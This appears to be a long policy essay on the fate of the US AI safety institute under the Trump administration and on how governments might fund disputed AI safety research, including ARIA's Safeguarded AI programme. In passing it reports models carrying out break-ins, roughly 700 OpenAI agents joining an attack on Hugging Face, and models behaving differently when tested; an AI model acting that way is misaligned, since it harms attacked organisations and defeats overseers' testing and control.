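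Lutnick's list overlapped heavily with the requests that leaders of the House committee on competition with China had made to him the previous month. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the decision. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie presents the change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, with support from both parties.

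The White House published the plan Trump had ordered, *America's AI Action Plan*, in July 2025. It was mostly about removing regulations, building data centres and exporting American technology. The president's advisers also told NIST to take misinformation, diversity and climate change out of its framework for managing AI risks. But one section covered interpretability, control and robustness. Control means keeping a system within set limits even if it behaves badly, and robustness means resistance to inputs an attacker has designed to make a model fail.

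The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, lead a programme on AI interpretability, control and robustness with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the National Science Foundation. The plan argued that developers often can't explain why a model gives a particular answer, which makes it hard to rely on one in defence or wherever lives are at stake. It also recommended that the government's next AI research strategy give the three subjects priority, and proposed an event at which academics would test AI systems for weaknesses.

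The administration was recommending work that many safety researchers consider central, just after it had removed the words "AI safety" from NIST's research agreement. This is less surprising because the plan's reason for the work does not depend on any prediction about human extinction.

#### What was funded under the plan

The president's advisers could recommend a research programme, but they could not appropriate money for it. Agencies had to use their existing budgets or ask Congress for more. There is little public evidence that the recommendation led to large new spending on interpretability or control. Its effect is hardest to judge at DARPA, which had been paying for research on explaining AI decisions since the 2010s and on robustness since 2019, and might well have made later grants for such work anyway.

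The easiest results to trace are at NIST, and most of them needed staff time more than grants. In May 2026 CAISI announced that it had renegotiated its testing agreements with companies to reflect the plan. NIST also reorganised the consortium because of one of the plan's recommendations. NIST and the NSF began an initiative on AI agents that includes research on agent security and on how to establish an agent's identity. According to NIST, CAISI signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and an agreement with the government's purchasing agency to help evaluate the models that federal offices buy.

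Two months after the plan, the NSF granted $250,000 for a research agenda on AI security, enough to pay for a committee and a report but not for many experiments. The plan gave interpretability, control and robustness official standing, which counts as a form of adoption. It offered much less to alignment researchers who had read it as a promise of grants.

### A director dismissed after four days

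In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but the White House removed him after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that White House officials had only then realised he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His qualifications do not seem to have been the reason for his removal. Technical experts on the newest models tend to come from the companies that build them, so a government that excludes people from one of those companies over a dispute has noticeably fewer candidates.

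His replacement, Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge of weapons if it refuses every question about them.

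The announcement soon disappeared from the Commerce Department's website. White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article.

### The end of published assessments

Trump signed that order on 2 June, asking companies to voluntarily submit their most advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before releasing them to other partners. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, then told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, but the centre kept testing models for the government.

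The officials were reacting to a real problem, since Anthropic's Mythos could carry out cyberattacks and a detailed account of what such a model can do might help an attacker. But the instruction covered every assessment, including any that would have been harmless to publish. The Wall Street Journal's sources also described a struggle over authority. Some officials thought Cairncross wanted more control over testing, and were annoyed that a new group would duplicate CAISI's work. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, worried that overzealous testing by any agency could slow the release of new models.

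CAISI had little influence over the largest decision of June, when the Commerce Department barred Anthropic for nearly three weeks from giving foreigners access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, its most capable models. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that the centre seems to have tested the technology days beforehand, and that Fall was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Cabinet members, White House staff and business leaders had more influence on the outcome. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, concludes that the administration had sidelined the centre without threatening to close it.

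In July the White House began a programme called Gold Eagle to coordinate reports of software weaknesses across the government. It named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, as NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* points out. Fall resigned the same month, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director, NIST Chief Raman to Serve*, quotes no reason for the resignation but reports an official's claim that Fall's appointment had always been interim. In November the centre still had no permanent director.

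Members of Congress began asking in August why the assessments had stopped, according to the Associated Press. In a separate letter that month about the restrictions on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it decided who could use a model, and argued that only a law could make the process predictable. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* adds that the White House had reportedly finished its framework for voluntary testing on time but had not made its contents public.

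By November, the Office of the National Cyber Director had refused to hand over key documents about the Trump administration's AI testing framework to the Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit that had sued for them and reached an agreement with the administration in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Outside researchers therefore can't check which tests the government uses or whether they measure what officials think they do.

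### The bill to put the centre into law

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would give CAISI a basis in law. The bill, sponsored by the California Republican Jay Obernolte, would also rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year for the 2027 to 2032 financial years, or $120 million in all.

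An authorisation only sets a limit on what Congress may later provide. Congress would still have to appropriate the centre's money each year, and could appropriate less. For 2026, it had appropriated up to $10 million.

Obernolte himself called $20 million insufficient and offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million. He then withdrew it, saying that nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. Transformer's sources gave a different explanation, that House rules barred the committee from exceeding a $20 million ceiling set by the members who control appropriations. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also supported a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill.

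The bill would also commission a study of whether the centre should leave NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Some members had discussed moving it to the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience with weapons, or to the Defense or State Department. They worried that the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth could conflict with testing for safety. The Defense Department would have a different conflict, because it wants to use the models.

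#### The comparison with Britain

The Associated Press puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, while Transformer reports that Britain spends almost six times as much. Both can be right, since the budget figures differ. At the exchange rate of October 2026, the £240 million that AISI received for four years comes to about $80 million a year, eight times CAISI's $10 million. Transformer counts about $15 million for CAISI in 2026, because the centre could also spend half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund. AISI's reported annual budget of £66 million, or about $89 million, is almost six times that.

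These figures exclude the £120 million that Britain promised AISI in October. Even without that money, AISI's budget is more than four times the $20 million that Obernolte's bill would give the American centre. The withdrawn amendment would have given the centre slightly more than that budget.

The British institute pays outside researchers as well as testing models, while the American centre mostly evaluates models and writes guidance. The gap in public support for research may therefore be wider than the gap in testing. But the NSF and DARPA also fund American research from their own budgets, and a full comparison of the two countries would have to include them.

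The UK's AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. Transformer reports that OpenAI and Anthropic credited AISI with finding several weaknesses in their 2026 models and credited CAISI with none. This suggests that AISI found more, but CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, and after June it could not publish its own account.

### The accord and "super intelligence"

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by their models, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The American law firm Crowell & Moring summarises the one-page accord in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task* (2026). Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring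 works. An independent auditor would then assess the controls, and a committee of the company's board would oversee both the team and the auditor.

Trump called this self-policing, and the accord has no legal force. It may still create some demand for safety research, because auditors need a way to tell whether a company's monitoring would catch a model trying to break out. But a company that hires a lenient auditor faces no fine. The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked in the Associated Press report what role was left for government testing if the companies also hire their own evaluators.

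The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" wherever the law allows. Agencies don't have to correct old documents, and the definition of artificial intelligence in existing law stays until Congress changes it. NIST's web page on AI, first published in 2017 and modified on 30 September 2026, is now titled *Super intelligence*.

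In 2025, US officials dropped the word "safety" because they disliked its associations. The 2026 order was meant to make the technology sound more impressive, and it affects both supporters and critics of safety research. Safety researchers already used "superintelligence" to mean a possible future system far more capable than people. If an official document applies the word to a program that sorts letters, readers can no longer easily use it to distinguish that program from the system some researchers fear. Anyone tracking federal research spending will also have to search for both "artificial intelligence" and "superintelligence". The public seems unconvinced by the change. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53 per cent preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9 per cent preferred the president's term.

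By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact for testing and joint research, as Lutnick had in 2025. The second renaming changed the centre's work even less than the first.

### The Super Intelligence Force

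On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs run the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon research and engineering, and the government's personnel office. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that Vice President JD Vance is a member and that Sacks takes part from outside the government.

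The force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. According to its reported charter, it will consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get round safeguards. It must also consider the harm that excessive regulation could do. At its first meeting, it asked the president's council of science advisers to study three subjects. *Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), from the conservative website RedState, lists them as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models.

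Model control is close to what safety researchers study, so the advisers could recommend funding it. They could also treat it as a question of who is responsible for a model's mistakes, which requires legal work more than experiments. Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who has worked with Obernolte on AI legislation, objected that the force had no lasting strategy authorised by Congress. The next president could dissolve it as easily as Trump created it.

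### Staff who report to the White House

In October the White House was reportedly planning to move three senior CAISSI officials into its own offices, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House, The Information* attributes the story to a White House official, who blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. A Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage the centre, so the White House had not simply taken it from him.

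On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two anonymous former government officials, reported that officials at CAISI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Such an arrangement leaves the centre formally within the Commerce Department but makes it harder for Congress to know whom to question about a decision.

Critics fear that political appointees will alter or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, thinks the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and pushes aside privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan experts to make these decisions. Others expect the centre to gain from being near the president, who could give it more prominence and perhaps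 more money.

The critics have the stronger evidence so far. White House officials had already removed a director because of his former employer and told the centre to stop publishing. There is no sign that anyone has altered a test result, but people outside the government would be unlikely to notice if someone had, because nothing is published.

Yet the centre's distance from the White House had not helped it either. In June and July its tests were competent, but the people making decisions could ignore them. The British institute is also close to the head of government, but it has continued to publish research and has received much more money. White House oversight could make CAISSI more influential while leaving its findings secret. Officials would benefit, but other researchers could neither check the tests nor learn from them. By November the extra money had not arrived.

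The arrangement also depended on who held office. *White House fires cyber director in wake of outages, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the White House dismissed Cairncross on 19 November. Four days later a White House official said that Clayton would do the job until the Senate confirmed a successor, according to MeriTalk's *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*. Clayton was then running the intelligence agencies, the Super Intelligence Force and the cyber office. Cairncross had stopped CAISSI from publishing, and Clayton could presumably reverse that just as easily.

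### What was easy to reverse

The duty to report safety tests lasted less than 15 months because it existed only in Biden's order. If Congress had passed it as a law, Trump would have needed a majority in both chambers to repeal it. No law protected CAISI's name, director or public reports either, so officials changed all of them without having to give reasons that anyone could challenge in court. Biden had founded the institute quickly by acting without Congress. If he had waited for Congress, there might have been no institute to inherit, since a bill with unanimous support in committee in 2026 still needed votes in both chambers.

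The testing has continued through every change. In July 2026 Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research at OpenAI, was still the centre's head of AI safety, although the word "safety" had been removed from its name. The institute had set up a group of experts from several agencies in 2024 to study national security risks, and that group was also still meeting. Anthropic and OpenAI kept their agreements through a change of government, and other companies joined them.

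The companies' support probably helped CAISI survive. OpenAI lobbied for it to have more money and duties, partly for commercial reasons. A developer that must have its models examined would rather deal with a small group of specialists than with several security agencies that might delay a release. Rivalry with China gave politicians another reason to keep CAISI. In April 2026 it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and it would have been hard for anyone in Washington to call that work a left-wing project.

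The AI Safety Institute's small budget is a less convincing explanation for its survival. Congress cancelled NASA's search for extraterrestrial intelligence, which cost about as much. Unlike the institute, that search had no industry support and no foreign rival to monitor. Lutnick's renaming of the institute also gave Republicans a body of their own to defend, which was probably easier for them than voting for Biden's.

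Companies didn't lobby for research on discrimination, and it gave the United States no lead over China. NIST dropped the subject from its research agreement in 2025, although bias returned as a subject for one of the consortium's groups the next year.

Obernolte's bill would make the centre much harder to abolish and might help it recruit people who want a secure job. It would not by itself stop a president from dismissing a director after four days. The centre's reports could also remain secret unless Congress required the centre to publish them.

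## Which funding arrangements suit a disputed field

A government that funds AI safety research must also decide who chooses the projects. It can ask other researchers to score proposals, give one programme director a budget, hire its own staff, or leave part of the choice to a lottery. In a disputed field, this decision largely determines whether sceptics can block a project and whether anyone can stop one that isn't working.

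### Who can refuse, object and stop

The partial lottery is the least familiar of these arrangements. Reviewers reject the unsound proposals, and the funder picks the winners at random from the rest.

| Arrangement | Who can veto a proposal | How critics are heard | How a failing line of work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed grants | Reviewers, and officials who can overrule them | As reviewers, often anonymously | The grant runs out and reviewers refuse another |
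| Programme director | The director and the agency's managers | When the director asks them or pays them to test the work | The director stops the payments |
| Government institute | Its managers and ministers | Through outside reviewers, legislators and the press | Managers move the staff to other work |
| Partial lottery | Reviewers at the first stage, then nobody | As first-stage reviewers only | The grant runs out and the researcher enters another draw |

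Peer review gives sceptics the most power when money is short. Suppose a funder asks five reviewers to score each proposal out of 10, and can afford only those that average 8 or more. A proposal that gets 8 from everyone wins a grant. One that gets 9 from four reviewers and 2 from the fifth averages 7.6 and gets nothing, although four of the five reviewers scored it higher. This is the right result if the fifth reviewer has found a fatal mistake. In a disputed field, though, the low score may just mean that the reviewer rejects the whole approach.

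A programme director could fund that proposal anyway, but others would find it hard to correct a director with poor judgement. The political appointees who now approve American research grants have similar discretion and don't have to know the field, so the case for discretion depends heavily on who has it.

An institute suits work that requires secret information or early access to companies' models. Critics can judge that work only if the institute publishes it, which CAISSI had stopped doing. Ministers can also end an institute's work for reasons unrelated to its results.

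New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some exploratory grants since 2013. A lottery makes it harder for one school of thought to take all the money. It also lets the funder measure what its grants achieve, because chance alone decides which applicants in the draw get funded. It is a poor way to fund several teams building parts of one system, since the draw may leave out a part the others need.

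Funders can also combine these arrangements, as AISI did in the Alignment Project, where its staff drew up a shortlist and outside experts reviewed it.

### How reviewers score novel proposals

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. The competition drew 150 short proposals for research on hormone-related diseases. Each of 142 researchers at the school scored 15 randomly assigned proposals from 1 to 10, producing 2,130 scores. The reviewers did not know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

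To measure novelty, the experimenters had a librarian label each proposal with standard medical keywords, then counted how many pairs of those keywords had never appeared together in a published paper. A proposal with four keywords has six pairs, so if three are new, half of its pairs are novel.

Boudreau and colleagues estimated that the most novel proposals scored about 2.7 points lower than the least novel, after adjusting for each proposal's topic, its author's record and features of the text. The most novel fifth accounted for most of the penalty, and a little novelty raised scores. This estimate used only the 689 scores for which they had full information about the author.

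The penalty depends heavily on those adjustments. Without them, the gap was only about 0.25 points, small enough to be due to chance. The experimenters argue that hidden differences between proposals are unlikely to explain the penalty, because adding more adjustments generally made it larger. This is a fair argument, but they could not assign novelty at random, and they concede that the most novel ideas may really have been worse. An earlier version of the study, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), found that proposals one standard deviation more novel ranked 4.5 percentile points lower, or about seven places out of 150.

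Reviewers also gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise, with the closest reviewers scoring roughly one point below the most distant. This finding has stronger support than the previous one because it rests on the random assignment. The scores were probably lower because experts notice more flaws. The experimenters looked for signs that reviewers were protecting their own interests and found none.

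This is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears that AI safety researchers would be too generous to each other. But the reviewers at the medical school didn't know whose work they were reading, and reviewers in a field as small as AI safety could often guess.

The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Differences between the proposals explained only 26 per cent of the variation in scores. A funder should therefore give little weight to small differences in average score, and could reasonably draw lots among proposals near the cut-off. Reviewers may still recognise the worst proposals, so a funder should not ignore them altogether.

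### Long-term support and dominant scientists

Funders can also support people instead of projects. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American charity, funds selected biologists for years and tolerates early failure. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2009) compared the institute's appointees with scientists funded by the NIH, whose grants had shorter review cycles, results specified in advance and little tolerance for failure at renewal. According to a web article on the study, the Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *make better science less limits longer time* (2009), the researchers followed the work of 73 scientists whom the institute began supporting in 1993, 1994 or 1995 up to 2006.

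Because the charity picks people who are already successful, the researchers gave more weight to NIH scientists whose earlier careers resembled those of the appointees, and then compared how much each group's output changed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that both groups had been publishing two highly cited papers a year. If the appointees later publish four and the others three, the estimated effect is one paper a year.

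Azoulay and colleagues found that the appointees produced high-impact papers at a much higher rate than the comparison group and moved into newer lines of research. But the weighting can correct only for differences that appear in the records. The charity's selectors may have noticed promise that a list of publications doesn't show, and the appointees may have had more money to spend.

Long-term support makes a failing line of work slower to end and can entrench the people who already lead, and these drawbacks matter more in a disputed field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin compared the fields of 452 eminent life scientists who died during their careers with similar fields whose leading scientist was still alive. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in the field afterwards, while other researchers published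 about 8 per cent more. The newcomers' papers drew on different earlier work and were disproportionately likely to be highly cited.

Outsiders seem to have been reluctant to challenge a field's living leader. AI safety research has few leading figures and one very large private donor, so newcomers may hesitate there too. A government can help them enter by reserving some grants for applicants who have never worked with the established groups.

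All these studies concern medicine and biology, where hardly anyone disputes that the diseases exist. Their findings about how people judge unfamiliar work and respond to incentives probably apply in part to AI safety, but they can't show that reviewers underrate AI safety proposals or that any particular proposal deserves money. The studies of careers also measured success largely by citations. An AI safety paper can be cited often by people who share its assumptions, or by companies that use it to make better products, without making any system safer.

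### ARIA's bet on mathematical guarantees

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) gives its programme directors wide discretion. In 2024 one of them, David Dalrymple, launched Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme that aimed to give mathematical guarantees about what an AI system would do. Dalrymple (2024) acknowledged in *Safeguarded AI* that most people considered this either impossible or impracticable, and an ordinary grant panel would probably have agreed with them.

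An evaluator can ask a model only a limited number of questions in a safety test, so a good result is little evidence of how the model would answer other questions. Dalrymple therefore wanted a proof that the probability of harm stays below some limit in every plausible situation.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), a position paper by Dalrymple and others, describes an approach to AI safety that requires three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's surroundings behave. A safety specification defines what must not happen. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the world model. One of Dalrymple's sample specifications sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the chance that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

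For an electricity grid, the world model would describe how supply, demand and equipment faults affect the network, and the specification might limit the chance of a blackout. A powerful AI system would search for the proof, and a much simpler program would check it. Finding a proof can be far harder than checking one, just as finding the two large prime factors of a 300-digit number is hard but a computer can confirm them instantly. The engineers would not have to trust the AI system that found the proof. Dalrymple called this whole arrangement a "gatekeeper".

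#### The stages and the objections

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections he expected. Critics would say that nobody can define safety mathematically in the real world, that a system with such guarantees would be too expensive to compete, and that nobody would use it even if it worked. One part of the programme would build modelling tools, another would train AI systems that could be verified, and the last would apply them to problems such as balancing an electricity grid.

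He planned to release the money in stages, beginning with theory. Innovate UK's *Safeguarded AI* advertised up to £3.5 million for the first year of theory, to be split among 10 to 16 projects. Small grants for possible applications came next, so that future users could influence the tools early. The largest award was to be a single £18 million grant for the machine learning, according to ARIA's *TA2 Phase 1 programme solicitation call* (2025). Under ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call*, the winner would have reported against technical milestones until the end of 2027.

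The theorists could change direction every few months, and Dalrymple intended to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's work. This encourages cooperation, but a group can also build on a shared mistake. The House Science Committee's leaders had made a similar criticism when they called AI safety research self-referential.

In a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds objected that the approach only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers worked directly on the specific harms they fear. The objection is serious even when the model is nearly always right. Suppose a valid proof shows that the chance of a blackout is at most 1 in 10,000 if the model is right, but there is a 1 per cent chance that the model omits something important. If the chance of a blackout in that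 case is 10 per cent, the overall chance is about 11 times the proven limit.

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, compared the plan with the models that structural engineers use to estimate a bridge's tolerances. Engineers have long experience of how steel behaves under load, but nobody has a comparable model of how millions of people respond to a chatbot. *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, an assessment of the original plan, doubted that researchers could be very confident that a system would behave safely in new situations, because they had no theory of the neural networks behind today's language models.

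*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the position paper's contributors, replied to Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson. Dalrymple's plan already contained a partial answer to their criticism. Human experts would audit each world model, and the system would keep comparing incoming data with the model's predictions. He also preferred applications that scientists already understood well. These precautions make the method seem credible for a power grid, but they don't help much with a general-purpose assistant.

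#### How ARIA changed the plan

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million competition shortly before applications closed. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) reports that Dalrymple mentioned to the agency's chief technology officer that they would more likely than not find no team worth funding. AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought ordinary models would soon acquire many of the abilities he had planned to pay for. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple and the chief executive agreed. ARIA put the £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, into the modelling tools instead.

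ARIA later dropped a planned round of applications to physical systems too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, progress in AI had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk systems openly available. Dalrymple became an adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped him run the programme, took over as director. In May 2026 Ammann wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that the changes were also made because countries had become less likely to agree in time to use gatekeepers. The programme now aims to help AI agents write software and design hardware that they can prove correct, starting with cybersecurity. It is due to finish at the end of 2027.

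The new aim has better evidence behind it. An earlier DARPA programme produced verified software that withstood repeated attacks on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive. But the new aim is more modest, because verified software, like the AI Biosecurity Lab's work, can protect people from a harmful AI system without making the system behave better.

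The case shows how quickly a director can end a line of work. A committee that had advertised a large grant might well have awarded it to the best applicant, however weak. ARIA's speed was hard on the applicants, who had prepared bids for a competition that no longer existed.

ARIA stopped the work because of a forecast about AI progress, not because a test had failed. Nobody yet knows whether a useful guarantee about a powerful AI system is possible, so the dispute between Dalrymple and his critics is unresolved. Dalrymple was unusually open about which of his assumptions had turned out wrong, but a less candid director could have quietly changed the goal and announced a success.

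ARIA's cybersecurity funding gives critics a more formal role. One track paid teams to build and verify critical software, and a second paid for attempts to break such systems. By September 2026 only the builders' track was still open, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The agency reviews applications to that track in quarterly batches and warns that it may fund none of them. This is a useful safeguard because officials don't have to fund weak proposals.

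### What specialists would fund

A director or an institute could also ask researchers in the field where the money should go. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical work on AI reliability and security, and 53 responded. Respondents rated the areas they knew for importance and tractability, each on a five-point scale. For importance, they rated how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. For tractability, they rated how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

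The survey team multiplied the two averages to get a score out of 25. Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow came first, with 21.25. Tests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons came second, with 20.22, and tests for deception and related behaviour were close behind. Theoretical work on why training succeeds scored poorly.

Many of these scores depend on three or four people. The top area's importance score came from three respondents, who all gave it a 5. If one had given it a 3, the area would have fallen from first to sixth. The respondents also rated their own specialities, and many were in the survey because they had published on them, so it is not surprising that 52 of the 53 found at least one area both important and tractable.

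The group of areas near the top is more informative than their exact order. Monitoring AI agents came fourth, with nine ratings on each scale, and security in systems of many agents came eighth. The survey closed 16 months before about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so the specialists were worried about the right thing here, although one success doesn't validate the whole list.

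The definition of tractability also counts against slow research. O'Brien and colleagues list several areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. Controlling access to models scored 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, and getting a model to reveal what it knows scored 4.25 for importance and 3.25 for tractability. A funder planning a ten-year programme cannot read its priorities from the ranking, because respondents were not asked about that timescale. They were also not asked whether AI safety research deserves money more than something else does.

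### Why reliable pilots are scarce

Staged funding should suit a disputed field because a government can begin without deciding who is right. Suppose three rival research agendas have chances of 40, 30 and 10 per cent of being the one that works, leaving a 20 per cent chance that none does. If the government can afford only one full-scale project and backs the favourite, it has a 40 per cent chance of success.

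Now suppose the government first runs a small pilot of each agenda, and the pilots always identify the right one if there is one. It then succeeds whenever one of the three works, which is 40 + 30 + 10 = 80 per cent of the time. If the pilots are informative only half the time, and the government backs the favourite otherwise, its chance of success is half of 80 plus half of 40, or 60 per cent.

Pilots also have a political advantage. A critic who thinks the second agenda is most likely to work would object to putting all the money into the first. But that critic could accept pilots, because perfectly accurate ones would identify the right agenda regardless of whose estimate of the odds was correct.

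This calculation ignores what the pilots cost. If paying for them left less money for the full project and cut its chance of success by a third, the 60 per cent would drop to 40 and the government would have gained nothing from the pilots. The calculation also assumes that the government can tell when a pilot has revealed nothing. If the uninformative half of the pilots instead pointed to a wrong agenda, and officials believed them, the chance would again be 40 per cent.

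Misleading pilots are a particular danger in disputed fields. The two sides often disagree about what would count as success, so a result that convinces supporters may not persuade critics. ALPAC could at least test how well readers understood machine translations, but researchers studying how to control systems more capable than people have to practise on weaker ones. A method that works on those may fail on more capable ones. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Short pilots also favour agendas that produce something quickly, whether or not those agendas would work in the end.

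Governments could make pilots more useful by using a lottery to spread small early grants among proposals that pass a basic check, then letting a director with a fixed budget and end date expand the promising ones. A different body should judge the results, since a director who has spent two years on an agenda will find it hard to call that agenda a failure.

Before a pilot starts, the funder should ask a supporter and a critic to agree in writing on a result that would count against the agenda. If they can't agree on one, the pilot may still produce good research, but officials shouldn't expect it to settle whether to pay for the full project.
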